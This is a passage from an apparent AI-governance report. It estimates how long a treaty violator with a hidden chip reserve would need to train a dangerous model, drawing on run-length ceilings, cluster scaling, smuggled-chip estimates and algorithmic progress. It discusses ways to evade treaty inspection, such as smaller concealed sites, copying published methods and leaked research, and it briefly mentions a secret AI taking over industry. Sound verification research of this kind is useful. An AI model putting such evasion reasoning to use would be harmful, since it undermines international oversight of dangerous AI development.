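The rates here are natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, so a threefold improvement each year is a rate of 1.10. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the longest worthwhile training run would last 3.6 years if only hardware improved, 1.2 years if training methods improved too, and 6.5 months if spending also grew.

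Epoch later repeated the calculation with newer estimates, assuming threefold algorithmic progress a year and hardware performance per dollar growing 1.35 times a year. As continuous growth rates, these sum to 1.40 per year, which gives a ceiling of 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Much of that width comes from uncertainty about algorithmic progress, which Epoch puts anywhere between twofold and sixfold a year. If run lengths kept growing at 1.4 times a year, they would reach the ceiling around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

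Epoch left out spending, reasoning that a developer can add chips during a run and so need not wait for a larger budget. This is only partly right, because a developer that keeps buying chips may still be stuck with the training method it started with, a case Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. When the budget grows quickly, the first months contribute little of the total compute, so starting later loses little compute and lets the whole run use a better method. With the 2022 growth rates, this shortens the ceiling from 1.2 years to 10.2 months. Epoch's newer rates, combined with spending that grows 3.5-fold a year, give about 6.4 months in the same formula. The 8.6 months is therefore probably somewhat too long under its own assumptions.

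A more basic objection is that developers may not think this way. A 2023 study tested the argument against 95 training runs of known length. The average run used a chip released two and a half years earlier, which roughly halved the computing speed per dollar, whereas developers trading time against better hardware would buy recent chips. Longer runs should also have used less cost-effective chips if their developers had given up better hardware to start sooner, but in almost every year they showed no such tendency. Some researchers from the open-source group EleutherAI said they could not plan around progress in hardware and software because it was too hard to predict.

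Two of the assumptions also look doubtful. New chips come out every year or two, so waiting an extra month usually brings nothing better. Chips keep their value after a run ends, because the owner can use them for something else or rent them out. A developer can therefore put many chips on a short run without wasting the money, which makes short runs more attractive than the formula implies.

The test still did not rule out the ceiling. The longest of the 95 runs took six months, within every version of the ceiling except the strictest, which was then 5.4 months. The critique's rough estimate was that runs before 2030 would seldom last longer than about six months. That agreement is weak support, since many other explanations would also predict short runs. Commercial developers seem mostly to weigh what more training would add against the disadvantages of releasing late. The formula is better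 read as an estimate of when extending a run stops being worthwhile than as a forecast of how long anyone will train.

### How an agreement moves the ceiling

An agreement that restrains AI would slow the growth that makes long training runs a poor choice. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the same formula to work out how long a violator might be willing to train. With all three kinds of growth at current rates, the limit is about 4.5 months. Rahman then assumes, after correspondence with Scher and colleagues, that under their treaty, hardware would improve by 6 percent a year and methods by 50 percent, while spending would grow by 3 percent. At those rates, the limit rises to 740 days, just over two years.

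Almost all of the remaining pressure to finish quickly comes from better methods. This is even more true for a violator with a fixed reserve of hidden chips, who can't get better hardware or a bigger hardware budget by waiting. The formula for such a violator should therefore include only the growth rate of methods, and the last two rows of the table show the result.

| Case | Hardware, per year | Methods, per year | Spending, per year | Longest worthwhile run |
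|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current growth (Rahman) | 1.37× | 3× | 3.5× | 4.5 months |
| Current growth without spending (Epoch AI) | 1.35× | 3× | left out | 8.6 months |
| Growth under the treaty (Rahman) | 1.06× | 1.5× | 1.03× | 24 months |
| Fixed chips, methods at current pace | none | 3× | none | 11 months |
| Fixed chips, methods slowed by the treaty | none | 1.5× | none | 30 months |

An agreement that controlled chips but left research alone would therefore raise the ceiling, but to less than a year. One that also slowed research could make runs of two years or more worthwhile. If research stopped completely, as Scher and colleagues intend, the ceiling would disappear for a violator with fixed chips, because no run started later would beat its current one.

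Allowing more time for a run reduces the size of the cluster that inspectors need to find. At 35 percent utilisation, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP needs 100,000 H100-equivalents to finish in 165 days, but only about 22,000 to finish in 740 days. The smaller site would draw about 22 megawatts and be easier to hide, but the violator would have to keep it secret for more than four times as long.

Whether a violator would accept that exchange depends on how much it fears being caught, which the formula leaves out. A government that expected inspectors or an air strike would prefer to finish early, even if a longer run gave it more compute for its money. The 740-day figure is useful for estimating what a small hidden cluster could achieve if nobody found it, but it doesn't guarantee two years of warning.

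### The work outside the final run

Published run lengths usually cover one successful run, and often only its pre-training. Producing a finished model takes considerably longer.

Much of the extra work comes before the final run. Microsoft AI tested each proposed change to its model's design on a "ladder" of smaller models, ranging from 365 million active weights to about 35 billion. If a change still helped as the models got larger, it became part of the next baseline, and the team repeated the process. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of another open model first trained two smaller versions, partly to check their data and equipment. Based on the reported model sizes and amounts of data, those two models took about 18 percent as much compute as the final one. The largest companies also devote a lot of their computing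 to experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, regards experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run.

A covert project could finish this work before its cluster was ready, or copy a published design instead. But a team that skipped the experiments would be more likely to waste the big run.

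Failed runs are harder to plan for. Sirovatka and colleagues had to change their method after their first attempts at the large model became unstable in the part that decides which experts handle each fragment. Sevilla and colleagues mention bugs that force developers to throw away half-finished runs. They also cite Meta's logbook for OPT, a 2022 model, in which the team reported that hardware failures kept them from training for more than a day or two at a stretch. If the violator in the 165-day example had to start again after two months, the project would take about 225 days. Other states can't count on that delay, because Microsoft lost only 6.5 hours to repeated work, and a violator that has trained large models before may do nearly as well.

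Further stages follow the main run. Microsoft trained its model on another 3.55 trillion fragments of text that emphasised science, mathematics and code, which at the earlier speed would have added about two and a half days. It then used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and the use of tools, and one for helpfulness and safety, and combined them. According to Lockwood, the largest of these jobs used 4,864 chips, compared with 8,192 for pre-training. Of those 4,864 chips, only 768 updated weights, while the other 4,096 ran the model to produce attempts at the tasks.

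Companies seldom say how long post-training lasts, but reported dates for two models allow a rough estimate. IT之家 reported that xAI's model with 1.5 trillion weights had finished its initial training in May 2026 and moved on to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) gave mid-June as the target for public release. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* described a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud and expected to have a very strong model in "a few weeks". Both cases suggest that post-training takes between a few weeks and two months. Adding this to the 165 days gives a total of six to seven and a half months from the start of pre-training to a finished model.

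The compute figure also leaves out some of the work. Epoch notes that "training compute" is hard to define because, for example, a developer may use a larger model to write training data for a smaller one. If the violator had to produce such data on its own cluster, that would take time the formula doesn't count.

Testing adds less time for a violator than commercial release schedules suggest. A company checks a new model for safety, reliability and cost before selling access to millions of people, but a violator only needs to know whether the model can do the job it was built for. It can test this on checkpoints during the run.

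## How more chips shorten the run, and where the speed-up stops

The example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes about 165 days on 100,000 H100-equivalents. At the same 35 percent utilisation, it would take 33 days on 500,000 and 11 days on 1.5 million. Those are the shortest times a violator could hope for, because they assume that useful work grows in proportion to the number of chips, and in large clusters it usually grows more slowly.

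### The critical batch size

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step updated, so the steps have to run one after another. Extra chips therefore shorten the run only if they make each step faster or let it achieve more.

The simplest way to use extra chips is to enlarge the batch of examples in each step and give each chip a share. A larger batch produces a more accurate correction, because chance differences between examples average out. Beyond a certain size, known as the critical batch size, the correction is already accurate enough that more text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier research to describe this:

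progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

When the batch is a tenth of the critical size, doubling it raises progress per step by 83 percent, so doubling the chips nearly doubles the speed. The gain falls to 33 percent at the critical size and 5 percent at ten times the critical size.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because its remaining errors are subtler and take more examples to detect. Researchers disagree about how fast it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their baseline that it rises by about half when training compute increases tenfold, while researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it roughly doubles.

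### Moving data between chips

Developers can also divide the model itself by putting different layers on different chips, splitting the grids of weights within a layer, or, in a mixture of experts, spreading the experts across chips. Each division leaves every chip with less work and more data to exchange. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory, so it reaches full speed only on blocks at least about 900 numbers wide. Connections between servers are even slower than the chip's connection to its main memory.

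Dividing the layers also creates idle time, since the chips with the last layers must wait until the text has passed through all the earlier layers. Developers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into portions and sending them through one after another. With ten groups of chips and ten portions, a simple schedule leaves each group idle 47 percent of the time. With a hundred portions, this falls to 8 percent, but the chips process the smaller portions less efficiently. Newer schedules can remove nearly all of the idle time, but they also need many portions.

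Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best combination of these methods for a cluster of a given size. For a three-month run on H100s, they found that utilisation drops below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain once the run exceeds about 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model that uses all its weights on every token, or about 7 × 10^28 FLOP for a mixture of experts.

Those runs are 40 and 140 times as large as the example, but a violator in a hurry would reach the limit with a much smaller run. The number of chips that can work together efficiently grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Training compute grows with the square of the number of weights, because a larger model also needs more data. The largest efficient run therefore grows with the square of the time allowed, so halving the time cuts it to a quarter. By this rule, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP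 reaches the limit if the violator tries to finish it in less than about 14 days, or 8 days for a mixture of experts.

Finishing in 14 days would take about 400,000 H100s at their full theoretical speed, or 1.2 million at 35 percent utilisation. How many chips can work together efficiently depends on why utilisation is low. If they lose time for reasons unrelated to the network, they have less data to exchange per second, so the limit is closer to 1.2 million. If slow communication holds them to 35 percent, the limit is closer to 400,000.

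Past the limit, adding chips still speeds up training, but by less. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. If it falls with the cube root, eight times as many chips halve utilisation and train four times as fast. The last column below uses the cube root and starts the slowdown at 400,000 chips, so it leans towards longer runs.

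| H100-equivalents | Days if speed scales perfectly | Days with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 165 | 165 |
| 500,000 | 33 | 36 |
| 1.5 million | 11 | 17 |
| 3 million | 5.5 | 11 |

Communication therefore adds three days to the violator's run at 500,000 chips and six days at 1.5 million. The run also has a minimum length, however many chips are used, because the signals in each step have to pass through every layer in both directions, and each layer takes at least a few microseconds. On Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumptions, the example run needs about ten million steps of at least 3.6 milliseconds each, which comes to ten hours, too short a time for anyone to organise a response.

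The limits would matter even less if a dangerous model took more compute. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would last 110 days on 1.5 million chips and could be shortened efficiently only to about 45 days, so a violator would run short of chips before communication became a problem. Declared projects are more likely to reach these limits. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a US national project could assemble about 27 million H100-equivalents and perform 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. That is several times the compute that a run of that length could use efficiently, even for a mixture of experts.

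The baseline dates from 2024 and probably underestimates how fast a run could go. Faster chips alone don't help. For models that use all their weights, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found a slightly lower limit for the H100 than for its predecessor, the A100, because arithmetic had sped up more than the connections had. But Nvidia's later GB200 and GB300 systems can link 72 chips at the highest speed, compared with eight in a standard H100 server. If any number of H100s could share such links, the three-month limit would rise twentyfold to 4 × 10^29 FLOP. With enough chips, a violator could then shorten the example run to about three days before efficiency fell. Racks of 72 should achieve part of that gain. If DeepSeek's finding about batch sizes holds for the largest models, the limit rises to about 3 × 10^33 FLOP and no longer matters, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather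 optimistic.

There is less experience with real clusters than these calculations suggest. Grok 4's training run used about 200,000 chips, and Colossus 2 was dividing its larger capacity among several models, so neither is evidence that anyone can train a single model on 1.5 million chips.

### Breakdowns and reinforcement learning

In the simulator, chips never fail. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures to be a real but probably manageable difficulty in clusters of a million chips.

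The number of failures depends on total chip-hours, which stay the same when more chips share a run of fixed size. But each failure can stop the whole cluster, so adding chips doesn't reduce the calendar time lost. Microsoft's run for MAI-Base-1 took about 4.2 million chip-hours and lost 6.5 hours to repeated steps. The example run needs about 400 million chip-hours on H100s. With the same failure rate per chip and the same loss per failure, repeated steps would add about 26 days, more than twice the 11 days the run itself takes on 1.5 million chips.

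A competent team would do much better than that by saving checkpoints more often and keeping spare machines ready. But it would need that system working before the run began, and a covert project has few chances to practise on a full-size cluster.

Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up, because the model has to write each attempt one fragment at a time before the software can score it. Extra chips allow more attempts at once but do little to speed up each one. If an attempt runs to 100,000 fragments and the model writes 50 a second, the attempt takes 33 minutes. A thousand rounds of attempts and updates would then take 23 days on any number of chips.

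Developers can reduce the waiting by using shorter tasks, or by starting new attempts before the last update is complete, though the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. But post-training time probably won't shrink in proportion to the number of chips. If post-training still took a few weeks to two months, a project with 1.5 million chips would need roughly five to eleven weeks from the start of pre-training to a finished model, compared with six to seven and a half months on 100,000 chips. The project would then be only three to five times as fast with fifteen times as many chips.

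A violator might need less time than these commercial schedules suggest. But once pre-training takes only two or three weeks, the length of post-training affects the warning time more than adding another million chips would.

### How large a hidden reserve could be

An April 2026 report by Isabel Juniewicz, summarised on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, enough to finish the example run in about 25 days if speed scaled perfectly. These chips evaded US export controls but were not necessarily hidden from everyone, and most are presumably doing ordinary commercial work in Chinese data centres. They made up roughly a third of China's computing capacity, so moving them all into a secret programme would have been a large sacrifice.

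Public records would be a poor guide to what was missing, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems but only 10 to 20 percent of the capacity it was meant to measure.

The most detailed public attempt to estimate a hidden chip reserve is in *AI 2040*, the scenario that Gan's model examines, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In Plan A, its main storyline and its recommendation, the United States and China move the world's chips into data centres that both sides can inspect. In one branch, China cheats, and *AI 2040* assumes that the secret programme has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

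That is 0.25 percent of the world total, and the group's own estimates go considerably higher. According to a reader's comment on the scenario, its supplement on covert projects gives an 80 percent interval of 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. With a world total of 200 million H100-equivalents, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that both countries act competently, and that the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of the violation. The same reader gave the median as 1.5 million, and someone replying accepted that number but pointed out that it does not yet account for detection.

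In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, reports that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The untraced 1.5 percent would be 3 million H100-equivalents, just above the top of the quoted interval.

| Hidden reserve in 2029 | H100-equivalents | Days if speed scales perfectly | Days with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
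| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 83 | 83 |
| The branch in which China cheats | 500,000 | 33 | 36 |
| Median | 1.5 million | 11 | 17 |
| Astral Codex Ten's 1.5 percent | 3 million | 5.5 | 11 |

The branch therefore follows a cheat whose chip reserve is a third of the median. Anyone planning how quickly to respond should prepare for at least the median reserve, which halves pre-training time.

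However, hiding 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be a very large undertaking. At one kilowatt each, as in the earlier examples, they would need 1.5 gigawatts, though newer chips need less power for the same capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The violator would need 15 sites of that size, and links between distant sites are far slower than those inside one building. The slowdown could then begin well below 400,000 chips, unless Harack and colleagues' pessimistic assumption about distant data centres is right. A violator might instead use the reserve for several separate runs, which would produce more models but not finish the first any sooner.

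### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

An agreement might count as well verified if inspectors could account for 99 percent of the world's chips, but how much protection that gave would depend on when they counted. *Compute Forecast*, part of the earlier AI 2027 scenario, projected that the world stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. The last row uses Plan A's figure of 200 million.

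| Date | World stock | Missing 1 percent | Days if speed scales perfectly | Days with the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 million | 100,000 | 165 | 165 |
| December 2027 | 100 million | 1 million | 17 | 22 |
| Start of 2029 | 200 million | 2 million | 8 | 14 |

With the same 1 percent error, pre-training takes more than five months in the first row and two weeks at most in the last. To keep the run at 165 days, inspectors would have to account for 99.9 percent of chips in December 2027 and 99.95 percent at the start of 2029. At the projected growth rate, each year of delay in reaching an agreement cuts the length of the run by more than half, before any slowdown.

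Negotiators should therefore set the tolerance as a number of chips. They could start from the shortest run they would accept, work out how many chips it would take, and require inspectors to show that no party could be hiding more than that.

Expressing the hidden chips as a percentage of the world total would also be misleading after the agreement began, because the supervised stock keeps growing under Plan A. If inspectors track every new chip, a hidden reserve of 500,000 chips falls from 0.25 percent of the total to 0.025 percent once the total has grown tenfold. The official figures would look ten times better, but the hidden cluster could still finish the run in 33 days.

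### Why a small share may still mean slow research

AI Futures Project makes the strong counterargument that a dangerous model takes far more than one training run. Researchers have to run experiments to discover how to build it, and those experiments also need chips. In the scenario, about 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research and development. A secret programme with 500,000 has about a two-hundredth as many.

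The group's best guess in *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) is that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI increasingly improves itself, six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation held down to a two-hundredth of the computing, a secret programme would be about 60 times slower than the world's open research combined, with a range of 18 to 120. With the median reserve of 1.5 million, it would be about 26 times slower.

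That extrapolation goes far beyond a tenfold cut, and no single company has all of the world's research chips, so the gap between the secret programme and the leading company would be smaller. The scenario's own branch is also less extreme. One reader took it to mean that the secret programme reaches superintelligence in about 2044, roughly 14 years after the pause takes full effect, and objected that more than ten years is too long for work that would have taken one year in an open race. The objection has some merit because Plan A makes nearly all AI research public, which would give the secret programme most new methods without running its own experiments. AI Futures Project replied that computing capacity is a key driver of progress, and that it wants permitted progress to come mainly from adding chips because a secret programme can copy published methods but not chips.

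Larsen says the team that made the estimate of more than a decade remains substantially unsure about it, and that many members had different intuitions about covert projects. Another reader quotes a passage in which AI Futures Project puts a covert project's chance of success in this scenario below 10 percent and concludes that it would not be worth trying. The reader replied that China might still gain from the agreement, because it slows the United States, and could run a secret programme on the side.

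The decade and the 33 days measure different things. At 35 percent utilisation, 500,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP a year, enough for 11 runs the size of the example. That is very little for a research programme competing with the rest of the world, but a violator that already knows how to train a dangerous model needs only one successful run. Its researchers might have worked out the method before the pause, or the agreement might have stopped development just short of dangerous models. In either case, the violator's small share of world computing gives no protection, and the warning time is close to the length of the run plus post-training.

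A lower limit on permitted AI would leave a cheat with more research to do alone, so the reply would apply more strongly. Plan A first sets the limit at a level from which racing would reach superintelligence in about a year, and later raises it to roughly the level of top human experts. By then, most of the research a secret programme would need is already public.

Some critics of Plan A would rather dismantle most of the world's chips and the factories that make them. AI Futures Project considers this a serious option but warns that it would make a small reserve of chips more valuable. A secret programme with 100,000 chips matters little strategically while the world runs hundreds of millions, but if everyone else had given up their chips, it might be only a few years from automating AI research by 2040. One critic replied that a secret AI would then find no large robot industry or computing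 base to take over, and that other countries would notice if it tried to build one. The critic also thought that chips mostly fail after about five years of use, which would hurt a programme that needed a decade far more than one that needed a month.

Dismantling other countries' chips would not lengthen the violator's run. A violator with 100,000 hidden chips would need 165 days to complete the example run, whether the rest of the world had 200 million chips or none. An agreement can lengthen that time only by finding some of the hidden chips or by preventing a drop in the compute needed to train a dangerous model.

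## How better methods reduce the compute needed

More chips make a cluster faster, whereas better methods reduce the amount of work in the run. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data as well as better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, a run that takes 165 days now will, after t years on the same cluster, take

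165 ÷ r^t days

Epoch AI estimated r at 3, with an interval of 2 to 6, in its analysis of run lengths. If methods improve threefold a year, the example run would take 55 days after one year of progress and 18 days after two, even if the violator adds no chips. By then, pre-training may take less time than post-training, which better pre-training methods would not necessarily shorten.

A violator could instead use the gain to build a smaller cluster. Scher and Thiergart calculate that if the compute needed fell threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. In the example, after two years of progress, about 11,000 H100-equivalents could finish the run in 165 days. They would draw 11 megawatts, barely more than the smallest site that satellites can reliably detect. After eight years, the 16 chips that the draft treaty lets anyone keep unsupervised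 would be enough. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on compute would probably stop working.

### How researchers measure the rate

To estimate r, researchers need to know how much compute each model took, how capable it is and when it came out. They can then pick a level of capability and see how the smallest amount of compute that reaches it has fallen over time. Or they can fit all the data at once with a statistical model that relates compute, capability and date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also holds training compute fixed and measures how much more capable models have become.

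The data are poor, because companies seldom publish training compute and standard capability tests stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. Some trend lines therefore depend on a handful of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that pace held for a year, the improvement would be nearly 250-million-fold.

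Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by Anson Ho, collects the more serious estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. For pre-training, the central estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 20 a year, and some of the intervals extend into the hundreds. Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50, though Ho says this guess could easily change. Parker Whitfill has argued that an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues could be as much as nine times too fast, because it assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time.

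The table applies four rates to the example run. The last column shows how long it would be before a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, could match what a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP achieves now.

| Yearly fall in compute | Days after one year | Days after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch's interval) | 83 | 41 | 9.0 |
| 3× (Epoch's central estimate) | 55 | 18 | 5.7 |
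| 6× (high end of Epoch's interval) | 28 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 17 | 2 | 2.7 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a still higher estimate, 16× to 60× per year. It combines Epoch's compute figures with scores from a published index of model capability, fits a line at each capability level and averages the slopes. The result measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 account for most of the result. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. The reader expected that excluding those two models would give a rate close to earlier estimates.

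The objection is probably right about progress at the frontier, but a violator may only need to catch up. The example run uses the same amount of compute as Grok 4, which the reader put in the same group. Only a month after Grok 4's release, a developer with methods as efficient as GPT-5's would have needed about 33 days instead of 165 to match it. The time needed to copy the first dangerous model's abilities could fall very quickly at first if that model is trained as inefficiently, but the slower frontier rate is a better guide if its developers train it efficiently.

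### The cost of training and the cost of use

Estimates of falling AI costs often mix up training a model with running it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 revision of an online essay, compares three similar figures. Epoch found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year. The third figure, threefold a year, is based on the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. Those prices mostly reflect what a model costs to run, so the third figure supports the two training figures less than it appears to.

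The compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it can move in opposite directions. A model with half the weights that trains on four times as much text takes half as much compute to run and twice as much to train. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, shifted compute from training to use. Epoch estimates that the early ones improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would, but they take substantially more compute to run.

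Only the compute needed for training affects how long the violator's training run takes. Once the model is trained, the compute each copy uses determines how many copies the violator can run.

Some apparent savings in training compute also depend on earlier training that isn't included in the figures. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, but someone had to train the larger model first. A violator can save compute this way only if it already has a stronger model for the new one to learn from.

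### Whether the gains depend on scale

Earlier research had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Even with published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total reduction was less than a factor of 100.

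Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing gain to methods that save more as runs get larger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind current language models. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the design it replaced to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the scale of notable models in 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold. Most of it comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only twentyfold.

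A violator with 100,000 chips in a covert cluster would get the full benefit of the methods that already exist. An H100 at full speed performs 10^16 operations in ten seconds. The violator would get the full benefit because the example run is tens of thousands of times larger than even the 2023 models.

The finding matters more for how fast the required compute will fall in future. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some of the apparently steady flow of inventions was really developers moving to larger runs, where the same few methods gave bigger savings. Without the growth in compute, the gains would have been much smaller. An agreement that stopped runs from growing might therefore push r well below 3. It would also make it harder to find new methods whose benefits only appear in large runs.

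There are good reasons not to rely on this. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues were tiny, and reaching 2023 levels meant extrapolating at least ten-thousandfold. They also ran no experiments on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) describes a small-scale comparison of the improvements in model design and in training data since GPT-2. In what it calls a naive reading of the result, better data explains most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Ho also thinks data is the likelier explanation for the past year's gains, because models improved without much growth in training compute. If so, a limit on the size of training runs might slow progress much less, and a violator could copy a better dataset as easily as a better algorithm.

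In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much hardware it took to develop 36 of the methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them could have been developed with at most eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, whereas Gundlach and colleagues think they might slow it substantially.

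The studies disagree partly because Barnett counts methods, while Gundlach and colleagues weigh them by how much compute they save. A few methods account for most of the savings, so half of the methods could represent much more or much less than half of the progress. But eight H100s is only half of what the draft treaty lets anyone own without supervision, so the treaty could not depend on its chip rules to stop research.

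### The draft treaty's limits on compute and research

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. They set the training limit slightly below the compute of near-frontier models in August 2025, partly as a buffer against better methods. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year, a permitted run could match DeepSeek-V3 after one year. The buffer between the limit and this report's example run would last less than six years at that rate, and less than three if the cut were tenfold a year.

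The head of the treaty's technical body could therefore lower the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Lower limits would keep permitted runs safe for longer, but they would not make training take longer on a cluster that inspectors had not found.

For that reason, the treaty would also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress, and even more about sudden jumps, which give little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another discovery of that size would shorten the example run from 165 days to 23 as soon as the violator learned of it. They also want the ban to cover research on approaches other than neural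 networks, which might need far less compute.

Enforcing the ban would depend mainly on monitoring researchers and hearing from whistleblowers, whom the treaty would protect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow and inspectors to interview. Declared training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors would read the training code and treat any unfamiliar method as evidence of banned research. These measures would not directly reveal research done in a secret laboratory, or on a few chips in an ordinary one.

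Even an imperfect ban on research would preserve a good deal of training time. Rahman assumed that methods would still improve by 50 percent a year under the treaty. The example run would then take 73 days after two years and 22 days after five. If methods improved threefold a year, it would take about a day after five years. If research stopped completely, the run would still take 165 days.

The average rate is a less reliable guide to a violator that does its own research. A secret programme with few chips for experiments would probably progress slowly, but it would keep its findings to itself, and outsiders would still be estimating the length of its training run from the methods they knew. A leak would be quicker, because one researcher with a memory stick could hand over several years of a company's work.

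### Published methods and Plan A

Because a secret project can copy methods but not chips, Plan A mostly holds back methods while letting the supervised stock of chips grow. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, has criticised the plan for accumulating "dry tinder". If the agreement broke down, governments could quickly use the extra chips for the research it had forbidden. A version of the plan that limited chips instead would avoid this, and might be easier to enforce.

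Suppose an agreement allows AI developers a tenfold increase in what they can train. If the whole increase comes from extra chips in supervised data centres, as in Plan A, the violator's run still takes 165 days. If it comes from better methods that the violator can copy, the run takes 17 days. Plan A's choice is therefore better against a secret cluster, but it leaves ten times as many chips available for a race if the agreement collapses openly. The alternative is better against a government that takes over its declared data centres.

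The plan's openness works against this advantage. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, calls "total research transparency" the heart of Plan A. Everyone could see almost anything an AI researcher could, including training code and model designs. The weights would stay secret, even from the researchers. Outside scientists could look for dangers nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies could spot rule violations by reading each other's code.

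A secret project could read the same code. Governments could agree to ban a worrying method, but only after the violator had seen it. Plan A's limits on algorithmic progress would leave less worth copying, but still some. The blog's author doubts that full transparency will happen, since companies would lose most of their intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The author expects a narrower system of outside audits, which would reveal less to a secret project but also tell honest governments less about what the companies were doing.

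### AI systems that do AI research

All of these rates could rise if AI systems do more of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best public evidence that this has started. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

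If training efficiency also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and the example run would fall to 18 days after one year instead of two. This conversion is rough, because METR measured capability, not the compute needed to reach it. The estimated speedup also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. At 1.4, the run would take 35 days after one year.

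METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redacted evidence includes the analysis of bottlenecks.

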